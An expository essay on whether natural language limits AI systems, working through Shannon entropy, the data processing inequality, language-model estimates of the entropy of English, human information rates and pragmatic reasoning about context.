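# Does a language interface limit what an AI system can know or do? Natural language as a narrow channel

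## What does it mean to call language a narrow channel?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. People mostly use these systems by typing or speaking a request and getting an answer in sentences. Critics who call language a narrow channel mean that words carry too little information, or carry it too slowly, for what people want from the system.

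The criticism has several versions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in a Paris talk that text misses most of how the physical world behaves (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*). *Interaction Models*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that turn-by-turn chat limits how much of a person's knowledge and intent reaches the model, and how much of the model's work the person can understand. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys work on latent communication, in which models send each other their internal numbers instead of words, because putting a computation into a word discards most of it.

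### Five places where words can run short

These complaints are about different things, as an example shows. Suppose a driver asks a system about a rattle in an engine. The system learned about engines from its training data, and if that data was all text, it included many descriptions of rattles but no recordings of them. The driver has to describe this particular rattle in words, which is the passage from human to system. The system may then write out intermediate steps, or send messages to other models, before it settles on a diagnosis. It answers in text that the driver must read and judge, which is the passage from system to human. If the system can also query the car's diagnostic software or order a part, it does so by writing commands, which is the passage from system to world.

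A limit at one of these five places need not be a limit at another. A driver who attaches a recording gives the system more than a written description, but still gets a written answer. Two models that exchange internal numbers may use fewer words without either holding more information about engines. A model with no sound in its training data may still find the fault if the diagnostic software returns a code for it.

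LeCun's complaint is mainly about training data, but in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he also warned against systems that act without being able to predict the consequences. Thinking Machines is concerned with how information passes between person and system in each direction, and only part of its complaint is about words. The company also objects that the model perceives nothing while the user is typing and takes in nothing new while it is answering, but these limits come from turn-taking, which could be removed without giving up language.

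### Measuring information

Calling a channel narrow requires a unit of width. The usual one comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages. He measured information by how many other messages the sender might have chosen and how probable each one was, and he set aside the message's meaning as "irrelevant to the engineering problem."

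Take eight objects on a table, and a speaker who has one of them in mind, each with the same probability. A listener can find it with three yes-or-no questions, halving the candidates from eight to four to two to one. The answer to each question, when both answers are equally likely, is one bit of information, so naming the object takes 3 bits, which is the logarithm of 8 to the base 2. Where the probabilities differ, Shannon's formula for the entropy $H$ gives the average number of bits:

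$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $X$ is the object the speaker wants, and $p_i$ is the probability that it is the $i$-th one. With eight probabilities of 1/8, the formula returns 3. If the speaker wants the mug half the time and the other seven objects share the other half equally, it returns about 2.4, because the listener can often guess. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain.

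Now let the eight objects (equally likely again) come in four colours, two of each, and let the listener already know that the speaker wants something red. Only two candidates are left and 1 bit will settle the matter. This remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy, written $H(X \mid Y)$ for the uncertainty about the object $X$ once the colour $Y$ is known. Strictly it is an average over all the values that $Y$ can take, but here every colour leaves exactly 1 bit. The difference between the uncertainty before and after is the mutual information:

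$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = 3 - 1 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

The calculation is the same whether the listener learned the colour from the speaker's words or by glancing at the speaker's hand. The speaker doesn't need to put into words what the listener already knows from another source.

The size of a message is also a poor guide to how much information it conveys. The phrase "the red mug" has eleven characters, including spaces, so it takes up 88 bits on a computer that stores each character in eight bits. But the phrase can convey at most 3 bits about the object, because there were only 3 bits of uncertainty about it.

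### What processing cannot add

Suppose a speaker says only "the red one" and could mean either a red mug or a red key. The listener can translate the phrase into French, look up "red" in an encyclopedia, or feed the words to the largest language model, but one bit of uncertainty will remain because nothing in the phrase distinguishes the mug from the key.

The general statement of this is the data processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give it as follows: if some source $W$ produces data $X$, and someone then computes $Y$ from $X$ by any procedure, with or without an element of chance, then

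$$I(Y;W) \leq I(X;W)$$

The processed version cannot hold more information about the source than the data did. It may hold less, and it holds the same amount if the processing throws away nothing relevant.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, apply this to conversation. They write $M$ for the meaning a speaker intends, $U$ for the utterance and $Z$ for any representation that a system computes from the utterance alone, such as the internal numbers of a language model. Then

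$$H(M \mid Z) \geq H(M \mid U)$$

which is to say that a listener who has only the representation is at least as uncertain about the meaning as one who has the words. In terms of mutual information, $I(M;Z) \leq I(M;U)$. The result covers every possible system of this kind, including a perfect learner with unlimited training text.

In this form, the bound applies only to a system that works from the utterance alone. A system that also sees the table or remembers yesterday's conversation has another source of information. A model may well have learned that people ask for mugs more often than for keys, which will improve its guesses, but this knowledge predates the speaker's choice and doesn't reveal which object the speaker wants today. The entropy calculation already counts such regularities in the probabilities $p_i$.

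The inequality applies to photographs as well as to language, since no analysis of a picture can recover what the camera failed to record. It implies that if words leave something out, no later computation on those words can restore it. How much they leave out has to be measured, so the theorem cannot by itself show that language is narrow.

### From tokens to hidden states and back

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the numbers at one token draw on those at earlier tokens. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is another list of numbers that reflects the token and what came before it.

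To produce text, the model uses the hidden state at the last token to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. After "she reached for the red", it might give "mug" 0.5 and "key" 0.3, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. A sampling step picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The model can score every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the contrast with video, where LeCun says nobody knows how to compute a probability for every possible next frame.

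The model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel (prefill), but it has to generate its answer one token at a time (decoding). To avoid repeating work, it stores some intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and reuses them at every later step. The cache and the hidden states depend only on the tokens and the model's fixed weights, so if they were deleted, running the same model over the same text would reproduce them, up to rounding.

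Liu estimates that a single token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, while a hidden state of 4,096 or more numbers has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. This gap is the core of the case for latent communication. But raw capacity is only how much a hidden state could store, and the data processing inequality limits how much information about the prompt it can contain. A 100-token prompt, at 17 bits per token, carries at most 1,700 bits, so a hidden state that fixed weights compute from it holds at most 1,700 bits that depend on the prompt, however many numbers it has. With a 100,000-token prompt, this limit rises to 1.7 million bits and no longer constrains the hidden state.

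### Rate, volume and what a receiver can recover

Arguments about narrow channels often confuse three quantities. One is a rate in bits per second, which Shannon calculated by multiplying the bits per symbol by the symbols per second. His example was a teletype with 32 symbols. If any sequence is allowed, each symbol can carry 5 bits, so a machine that sends ten symbols a second has a capacity of 50 bits per second. Capacity is the maximum rate, and the actual rate can be lower. If an operator holds down one key, as everyone expects, the machine sends symbols but no information in Shannon's sense. In loose modern usage, "bandwidth" often means such a rate, but not always. Thinking Machines, for example, describes a "bandwidth bottleneck" in chat without giving a figure in bits per second.

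Volume is the total amount of data in a corpus or taken in over a lifetime, and LeCun's best-known comparison is between two volumes. According to figures in The Next Web, all the text on the internet comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read, while a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount by eye. On these numbers, the child takes in data about 100,000 times faster than the reader. The slow rate of reading matters much less to a model in training than to a person, because many processors can work through the text at once. Byte counts also overstate the amount of information in Shannon's sense. LeCun grants that video is highly redundant, so the child's total must be well below the raw figure. Text is redundant too, though to a different degree.

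How much a receiver learns from a signal also depends on what it can extract. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, a 2025 position paper, gives a hypothetical example in which one car tells another that it is slowing down because of an unsteady cyclist on the right shoulder. The paper puts the message at under 100 bytes, compared with megabytes for the equivalent camera images and laser scans. If the first car composed its sentence from its sensor data, the sentence cannot contain more about the road than the data did, and it surely contains less, since it omits details such as the cyclist's exact distance. Yet a receiving car with poor perception software may learn more from the sentence than from the raw data, because the first car has already identified the cyclist.

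Shannon's measures describe what a receiver with unlimited computing power could infer, so they ignore the work of inferring it. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is why the measures fit machine learning badly. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from rules that are short to write down and ended with megabytes of learned weights and superhuman play. In Shannon's sense, the rules and the learning procedure already determined the weights and the play, but no one could have worked those out without doing the computation.

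Finzi and colleagues also ran a more controlled test using elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Since the rules are deterministic, the first row fully determines the last, and the conditional entropy is zero for all three. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces periodic patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random, and kept improving slowly on rule 54 as the researchers used more computing power. Finzi and colleagues call the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data "epiplexity", and only rule 54 yielded much of it.

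A model may fail to answer a question from a text for either of two reasons. The text may lack the information, in which case the data processing inequality implies that a larger model reading the same words will also fail. Or the text may contain the information but the model could not work it out, in which case a better model, or the same one with more time to compute, may succeed from the same text.

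## How many bits does language carry?

English without capitals or punctuation needs 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely at every point, each would carry $\log_2 27$, or about 4.75 bits. In real text they are far from equally likely, and the information a letter carries, in Shannon's sense, depends on how predictable it is from the text before it. After "she drank her coffee from the red mu", a reader can easily guess the next letter, so that letter carries almost no information.

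### Guessing and betting

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured the information in English text with a guessing game. A subject saw a passage up to some point and guessed the next letter, trying again until the guess was right. The experimenter wrote down the number of guesses and moved on to the next letter. This produced a list of numbers for the passage, most of them ones.

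The list contains the same information as the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Where the list has a 3, the twin makes three guesses and writes down the third. By doing this for every number, the twin recovers the whole passage. The entropy of the text therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the numbers, which can be calculated from how often each number occurs.

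Suppose the subject gets 80% of letters on the first guess, 10% on the second, 5% on the third and 5% on the fourth. Shannon's formula gives those numbers an entropy of about 1.02 bits per letter. But the true figure could be lower, because the numbers don't record how sure the subject was. The same tallies would appear if 70% of the letters were certain, 10% were a toss-up between two candidates and 20% were a tie among four. The average would then be

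$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

so these tallies put the entropy somewhere between 0.5 and 1.02 bits. Shannon's bounds for printed English come from the same reasoning. When subjects could see the preceding 100 letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The lower one holds only if the subject always tries the most probable letter first, which real people don't quite manage.

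Thomas Cover and Roger King later asked people to bet on the next symbol instead of guessing it. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) says this gives tighter bounds. The subject divides a stake among the 27 symbols, and the part on the correct symbol pays back 27 times over. Someone who spreads the stake evenly breaks even and shows no knowledge of English, while someone who puts half of it on the correct symbol ends up with 13.5 times as much. A bet of a fraction $b$ on the correct symbol counts as $-\log_2 b$ bits, so half the stake counts as 1 bit and an eighth as 3. The average over many symbols estimates the entropy. The size of each bet also shows how confident the subject was, which the guessing game did not record.

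### A language model as the guesser

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the token that comes next had probability $p$, its code length is $-\log_2 p$, the number of bits an ideal compression program would use to encode it with the model's probabilities. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. The mean code length is the average over a long text, and training a language model consists largely of reducing it.

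The mean code length can't fall below the entropy of the text. Say that after some phrase, "mug" and "key" each really follow half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 spends 1 bit on average. A model that gives "mug" 0.9 and "key" 0.1 spends 0.15 bits when "mug" comes and 3.32 bits when "key" comes, or 1.74 on average. In general, if $P$ is the real distribution and $Q$ the model's, the mean code length $L$ is

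$$L = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \geq H(P)$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the cost in bits of the model's errors. It is zero only for a perfect model. Nobody knows the real probabilities of English, so nobody can work out this term and subtract it. A measured code length therefore shows only that English has at most so much entropy, and next year's model may bring the figure down.

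Scheibner and colleagues measured how the code length per character changes as a model is given more of the preceding text. They used four models with one to eight billion weights, and tens of thousands of long passages from a large collection of web pages. At 100 characters of context, the results lay within Shannon's bounds. The code length kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, where the measurements stopped, whereas Shannon had thought it levelled off at around 100.

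So text from several pages back still helps to predict the next letter. Much of the decline occurs because the model can predict a growing share of tokens almost with certainty as it sees more of the document. To check that this structure exists in English and not just in the models, Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters directly in the corpus and found slight correlations between characters thousands of positions apart.

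It is unclear whether the figure ever levels off. The physicists mention an old conjecture by Wolfgang Hilberg that the entropy per character falls towards zero as texts get longer, which would mean that a long book carries far fewer bits than its length suggests. Their results for web passages don't rule this out, but the figure falls much more slowly than Hilberg's curve. Poetry had longer code lengths, which did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues caution that such differences may come partly from what the models had already seen in training.

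Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar figure in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* from 925 short stories posted on Reddit. Using a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, they measured 2.56 nats per token. A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits, so the stories come to 3.69 bits per token, less than a quarter of the most a token could convey.

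The number of bits per character depends on how long the tokens are. It is about 0.92 at four characters per token and 1.23 at three. Scheibner and colleagues counted 4.79 characters per token for web text with one model's vocabulary, which would lower it to 0.77. All of these figures fall within Shannon's range, and his estimate of 1 bit per character, which makes English about 80% redundant, is still fair for ordinary prose. The rate varies with the kind of text. Zhong and colleagues found lower rates for children's stories than for fiction, and higher rates for modern poetry.

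They also asked where the predictability comes from. They had a language model split each story into at most four coherent parts, then keep splitting those parts down to single tokens. They calculated the entropy of a mathematical model that splits texts at random in the same way and got about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 they had measured. They take this as a sign that a story's organisation, from its main idea down to its phrases, accounts for much of its information rate. But the random-splitting model contains no words, and the two figures could agree for unrelated reasons.

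All of these estimates are for text that people wrote. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) found that about 100 million words of essays by 18 models had an entropy of around 0.6 bits per word, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech. If this is right, a chatbot's answer carries somewhat less information than a human answer of the same length.

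The evidence is weak, though. At 1 bit per character, a five-letter word should carry about 5 bits, so all these values are far too low. The method estimates entropy from how often short sequences recur, and Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples were too small for the longer sequences, which makes text look more predictable than it is. At the highest randomness setting, the calculation returned negative entropies, which are impossible. Sample size alone would not explain the models' lower values, because their sample was larger. The prompts might explain them, because the models wrote many essays from the same template, about countries, capitals, apples and mammals, while the human corpus mixed many genres.

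### Speech at 39 bits per second

Calculating an information rate also requires a speed. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured the information rate of speech in 17 languages, counting in syllables because languages differ so much in how they write down sounds. They timed people reading texts aloud to get syllables per second, and used separate written corpora to estimate how many bits a syllable carries in each language. Multiplying the two gave about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages.

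A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French research organisation where one of the researchers works. To reach 39 bits per second, a speaker needs nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, or just under five at 8 bits each. Languages with simple syllables, such as Japanese, tend to be spoken quickly, and languages with more possible syllables, such as Thai, tend to be spoken slowly.

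The figure of 39 bits per second is about three times the rate that Shannon's estimate implies. Speech at 160 words a minute, with five characters to a word, comes to about 13 characters per second, and so to about 13 bits. The two estimates differ because Coupé and colleagues allowed for less context, taking into account only the preceding syllable within the same word. Their method treats "mug" in the sentence about the coffee as the start of a new word with nothing before it, so it is about as surprising as it would be in a shuffled list. A listener who has heard the rest of the sentence would hardly be surprised. Zheng and Meister (2024) make the same criticism in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, saying that the figure leaves in much of the redundancy of language and that the true rate is lower.

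The similarity between languages could hold after this correction only if longer contexts remove about the same share of the information in each language, which the study did not measure. The sample is also narrow for a claim about all human languages. Commenters on *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that the sample omits several of the largest language families and that all its Indo-European languages come from Europe.

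### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, make the broader claim that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, with or without words. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters to a word. At Shannon's 1 bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. They add that typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which suggests that their speed depends on the redundancy of English.

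Other tasks give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it from memory. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to memorise one, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A shuffled pack of cards has about $2^{226}$ possible orders, and the fastest person to memorise one took 12.74 seconds, a rate of nearly 18 bits per second. Zheng told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that she had doubted the estimate at first but then found a similarly small number "in almost every behavior."

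The surveyed rates vary more than the headline figure suggests, from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects in brief flashes. The paper treats a factor of five as unimportant because it compares these rates with a much larger number.

The eye's capacity can be estimated from its cones, the cells that handle daylight vision. A cone's voltage can vary over a range of about 100 millivolts, with noise of about 1 millivolt, which gives about 100 distinguishable levels, or 6.6 bits per reading. The voltage can fluctuate up to 20 times a second, which allows about 40 independent readings, so one cone can transmit roughly 270 bits per second. One eye has 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 gigabits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion bits per second and conclude that the senses take in 100 million times as much information as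 behaviour uses.

The ratio depends on where one measures. The optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres. At 50 impulses per second in each fibre and 2 bits per impulse, its capacity is around 100 megabits per second, which lowers the ratio to 10 million. Both figures for the eye are capacities, while the typist's 10 bits per second is an actual rate. Cones send much less than they could, because in most scenes neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light. Even at a thousandth of their capacity, they would send more than 100,000 times as much information as the typist produces.

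Most objections concern the lower number. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that counting them would give a "vastly higher bit rate."

Zheng and Meister leave these signals out on purpose. They count only differences that matter to the task, so pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, illustrates this with someone turning a Rubik's cube. The choice of which face to turn adds to the total. The grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch serve that choice and add nothing. By this definition, Sauerbrei's point is correct but concerns a different quantity, and he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight."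 For a tightrope walker, the small corrections would be the task, and the count would have to include them.

Another objection is that people seem to perceive far more than they act on. Zheng and Meister reply that much of the richness of perception is an illusion. People feel they see a whole scene in detail because they can look at any part of it, but visual resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze.

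They also discuss whether the brain might absorb a great deal without awareness. They cite an old experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed to match. Narrowing the range of orientations from 180 degrees to about 40 corresponds to $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. This is weak evidence against extensive unconscious learning, because it shows only that one simple statistic of a scene takes few bits to specify. A child also learns how cloth folds and how water pours, and nobody has made a comparable calculation for that.

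People may also think faster than they act. Zheng and Meister argue against this from the cube record, since blindfolded cubers spend about as long inspecting the cube as solving it. If their minds were faster than their bodies, inspection should take less time than the solution. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) also found evidence for a low ceiling in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long participants saw them, then used participants' accuracy to estimate a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental processes that select what to attend to. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, because the existing estimates all come from people acting through their bodies.

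Typing and speaking run at about the same information rate as memorising cards or solving puzzles, and Zheng and Meister expect that even a brain implant would be no faster. If they are broadly right, this low rate comes from people rather than from words, and a different interface could not remove it.

The result also complicates LeCun's comparison between a child and a text corpus. At 10 bits per second, even a child who never slept would take in only about 160 megabytes in four years. LeCun's figure for the same child is $10^{14}$ bytes, more than half a million times as much. LeCun counts the data that reach the child's brain from the eyes, while Zheng and Meister count what a person can use in a task. The evidence from kittens does not settle how much of the larger amount leaves a lasting trace. A machine that trains on video also need not share the human limit.

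### Typing, speaking, reading and generating

The table below compares human and machine rates using the same conversion, 1 bit per character and five characters per word. The last column shows the range Shannon's bounds allow. The typing and speaking speeds come from Zheng and Meister, who take the speaking speed of 160 words a minute from guidelines on how fast to narrate a presentation.

Reading speed is harder to estimate. They calculate from eye-movement studies that a reader takes in 7 to 9 letters in each pause of 200 to 250 milliseconds, which gives 28 to 45 characters per second. But they also say that speed readers who reach 700 words a minute are reading at three times the normal rate, which makes the normal rate 233 words a minute, or 19 characters per second. The eye-movement figure may be too high because it leaves no time for the eyes to move or to go back over a line. The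 table shows both estimates.

A language model's speed depends on the model and the hardware. The last row assumes 50 tokens per second and the 4.79 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues counted.

| Activity | Speed | Characters per second | Bits per second at 1 bit per character | Bits per second at 0.6 to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 120 words a minute | 10 | 10 | 6–13 |
| Speaking | 160 words a minute | 13 | 13 | 8–17 |
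| Silent reading, from the speed-reading comparison | 233 words a minute | 19 | 19 | 12–25 |
| Silent reading, from eye movements | 7–9 letters per pause | 28–45 | 28–45 | 17–59 |
| Model output | 50 tokens a second (assumed) | 240 | 240 | 144–311 |

These numbers depend partly on how characters are counted. If the space after a five-letter word counts as a sixth character, the slower reading figure rises from 19 to 23 bits per second, and a reader at 238 words a minute would take in about 24. The 39 bits per second for speech doesn't belong in the table because it is based on a different measure of redundancy.

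Such adjustments don't close the gap between the person and the machine. At the assumed speed, a model produces text about 12 times as fast as someone can read it at 233 words a minute, and about 24 times as fast as a good typist can reply. Faster hardware widens the gap because it doesn't help people read faster.

### What the bits do not count

A product review of 2,000 characters carries about 2,000 bits, while the answer to "is the gun loaded?" carries at most one. Shannon's measure does not measure importance, and a person who asks an AI system a yes-or-no question may get everything they need from a single bit.

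The measure also doesn't depend on whether a text is true. An encyclopedia article that moves the battle of Waterloo from 1815 to 1851 has about the same code length as the correct one, or perhaps a slightly longer one, since a good model gives the right date a higher probability. Random letters have the highest entropy, at 4.75 bits each, but a reader learns nothing about the world from them. The amount a text reveals about the world is the mutual information between the two, which can't exceed the text's entropy but can be much lower. The rates in the table are therefore upper limits on how fast anyone can learn about a subject from words.

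The figures also assume a receiver who knows English well but has no special knowledge of the subject. Someone who rereads their own letter, for example, gets almost no bits from it. Someone with a copy of the model, the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling could reproduce a chatbot's answer exactly. For them the answer contains no information in Shannon's sense, though it may save them from having to run the model.

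A short message can also specify a lot when, as Jiang remarks, it only has to refer to and update a background that both people share. "Same as yesterday" has 17 characters and carries perhaps 17 bits, but it specifies the whole job to a mechanic who spent the previous day rebuilding a gearbox.

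## How much of the meaning is in the words, and how much in the shared context?

A builder shouts "Slab!" and a worker fetches him a stone slab. In this example, which Cheng and Cotterell take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the word alone means only a slab, but the builder means "Bring me the stone slab." Suppose the site stocks four kinds of stone and the builder needs each equally often. The worker already knows that his job is to fetch stones and where to take them, so he only has to learn which of the four to fetch, which takes 2 bits.

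He would learn no more from a full sentence, such as "Bring one stone slab from the pile to where I am standing". A short message can settle a lot because it only has to select among the possibilities the listener is already considering.

### Reasoning about what the speaker could have said

*Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dinner guest who asks for "the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. The listener will probably pass the one nearer to himself, since the guest is unlikely to ask for a dish she can reach. The phrase fits both dishes, so the listener chooses by considering why she asked.

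*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned this kind of inference into a calculation, the rational speech act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) applies it to three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

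The calculation starts with a literal listener, who goes only by what the words mean. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 1/2 each, and on hearing "circle", is certain that the object is the blue circle. The model then adds a speaker who prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" would always succeed and "blue" would succeed half the time, so the speaker says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker says each with probability 1/2.

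Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons back from the word to the speaker's choice. If all three objects were equally likely at the start, then

$$P(\text{blue square} \mid \text{``blue''}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

The listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

The gain in bits is tiny, since the literal listener has 1 bit of uncertainty left and the pragmatic one has 0.97. The gain is larger if speakers choose the more informative word more reliably. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliably they do this, and it is 1 in the calculation above. If $\alpha$ is 4, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" only one time in 17, so the listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.89 and has about half a bit of uncertainty left.

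Context enters through the starting probabilities. If the conversation has been about circles, the listener might give the blue circle a probability of 1/2 before hearing the word, and the other two objects 1/4 each. With $\alpha$ back at 1, a listener who hears "blue" now favors the circle, with a probability of 0.57.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people, each of whom saw one set of three objects online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which gave the starting probabilities, or salience, of the objects. A third group bet on which object the speaker meant by a word they knew. The model's predictions correlated with the first group's bets at 0.98 and with the third group's at 0.99.

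Sikos and colleagues point out that most items in this test were too easy or too hard to show whether listeners reason about the speaker. In about a third of the items, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning could not identify the target. Only about 17% let a listener identify the target by thinking about the speaker. In three new experiments, the model predicted listeners' choices no better than a simpler one, in which the listener rules out the objects that the word doesn't fit and then chooses among the rest by salience.

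An earlier replication, which Sikos and colleagues also discuss, supports the reasoning somewhat more strongly. Listeners chose among a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, which had salience ratings of 12%, 30% and 58%. If salience is set aside, the rational speech act model favours the green circle for either "green" or "circle". Word meaning and salience alone would have led 29% of listeners to choose it on hearing "green" and 17% on hearing "circle". In fact, 64% and 35% chose it.

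People evidently make such inferences sometimes, though less regularly than the correlation of 0.99 suggests. A single trial with an unseen stranger also gives them little reason to try. But even the simpler model relies on context, because salience is not part of the word's meaning.

### Why efficient language is ambiguous

Noam Chomsky has cited ambiguity as evidence that language is not well designed for communication. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that it makes communication more efficient. If the context $C$ tells a listener anything about the meaning $M$, then

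$$H(M) > H(M \mid C)$$

so a speaker who can rely on the context needs fewer bits than one who can't. The word "run" may refer to a score in baseball, a jog, a tear in a pair of tights or a series of events. If these four were equally likely, telling them apart would take 2 bits. Spectators at a baseball game already know which one to expect, so four separate words would spend those bits for nothing. An efficient language conveys only the $H(M \mid C)$ bits that the context leaves open, and its sentences will therefore look ambiguous to anyone who reads them out of context.

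They also argue that reusing words saves effort. Short, common words are easier to say and understand, but their number is limited. If two meanings rarely come up in the same situation, one easy word can serve for both. Pilots instead use a longer word, "Bravo", for the letter B because the short one is unreliable over a noisy radio.

If this second argument is right, easy words should have more meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues found that shorter and more frequent words had more meanings in large word lists for English, German and Dutch. The frequency result is weaker evidence, because a word with many meanings also has more occasions for use. The pattern for syllables was less consistent, and in one analysis longer German syllables appeared in more words than shorter ones. Piantadosi and colleagues say the information-theoretic argument, which is a proof, predicts only that ambiguity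 exists.

The linguist Peter Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, replies that they misunderstood Chomsky, who was describing a biological capacity for structured computation. Svenonius's objection is about what language is for, and it doesn't challenge the point that speakers can omit what the context supplies.

That point assumes that context takes little effort to use, and that speaker and listener have much the same expectations and the same ability to use context. Speakers seem to take both assumptions for granted. In an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues cite, people said "small bat" when a larger bat was also present. They were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other object was the animal, although "bat" was just as ambiguous. A computer program that receives only the sentence meets neither assumption, and the speaker may not notice that anything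 is missing.

### A ceiling for a listener without context

Cheng and Cotterell ask how well such a listener can possibly do. They define the context $C$ as everything other than the current utterance $U$, including earlier conversation, and assume that speaker and listener share it. The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning then splits into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

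The term $H(M \mid U, C)$ is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has both the words and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is generally small, because people usually understand each other. The term $I(M; C \mid U)$ is the number of bits the context adds for someone who already has the words.

Suppose again that a speaker says "the red one" and is equally likely to mean a red mug or a red key, so that $H(M \mid U)$ is 1 bit. If she always looks at the object she means, the context supplies the whole bit. If her eyes are closed and nothing else indicates which object she means, the context supplies nothing. If she looks at the right object nine times out of ten, the context supplies about 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47.

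Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts these bits into a limit on accuracy. Let a system guess the meaning from $Z$, its internal representation of the words, and let $e$ be the probability that it guesses wrong. Now imagine an assistant who corrects the guesses. She first has to say whether the guess was right, which takes $H_2(e)$ bits on average, where $H_2(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities $e$ and $1-e$. If the guess was wrong, she also has to say which of the other meanings was right. With $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings in all, that takes at most $\log_2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$ bits. Her corrections are enough to recover the meaning, so they must cover all the uncertainty that the system had:

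$$H(M \mid U) \leq H(M \mid Z) \leq H_2(e) + e \log_2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$$

The first step is the data processing inequality, by which no representation can leave less uncertainty than the words themselves. Rearranging gives the ceiling on accuracy:

$$1 - e \leq 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U) - H_2(e)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)}$$

Because $e$ appears on both sides, Cheng and Cotterell find the highest permissible accuracy numerically.

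With only the mug and the key, $\log_2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$ is zero, so the rearranged formula would divide by zero. The line before it still works and gives $1 \leq H_2(e)$, which is true only if $e$ is 1/2. So a system that has only "the red one" to go on will be right half the time.

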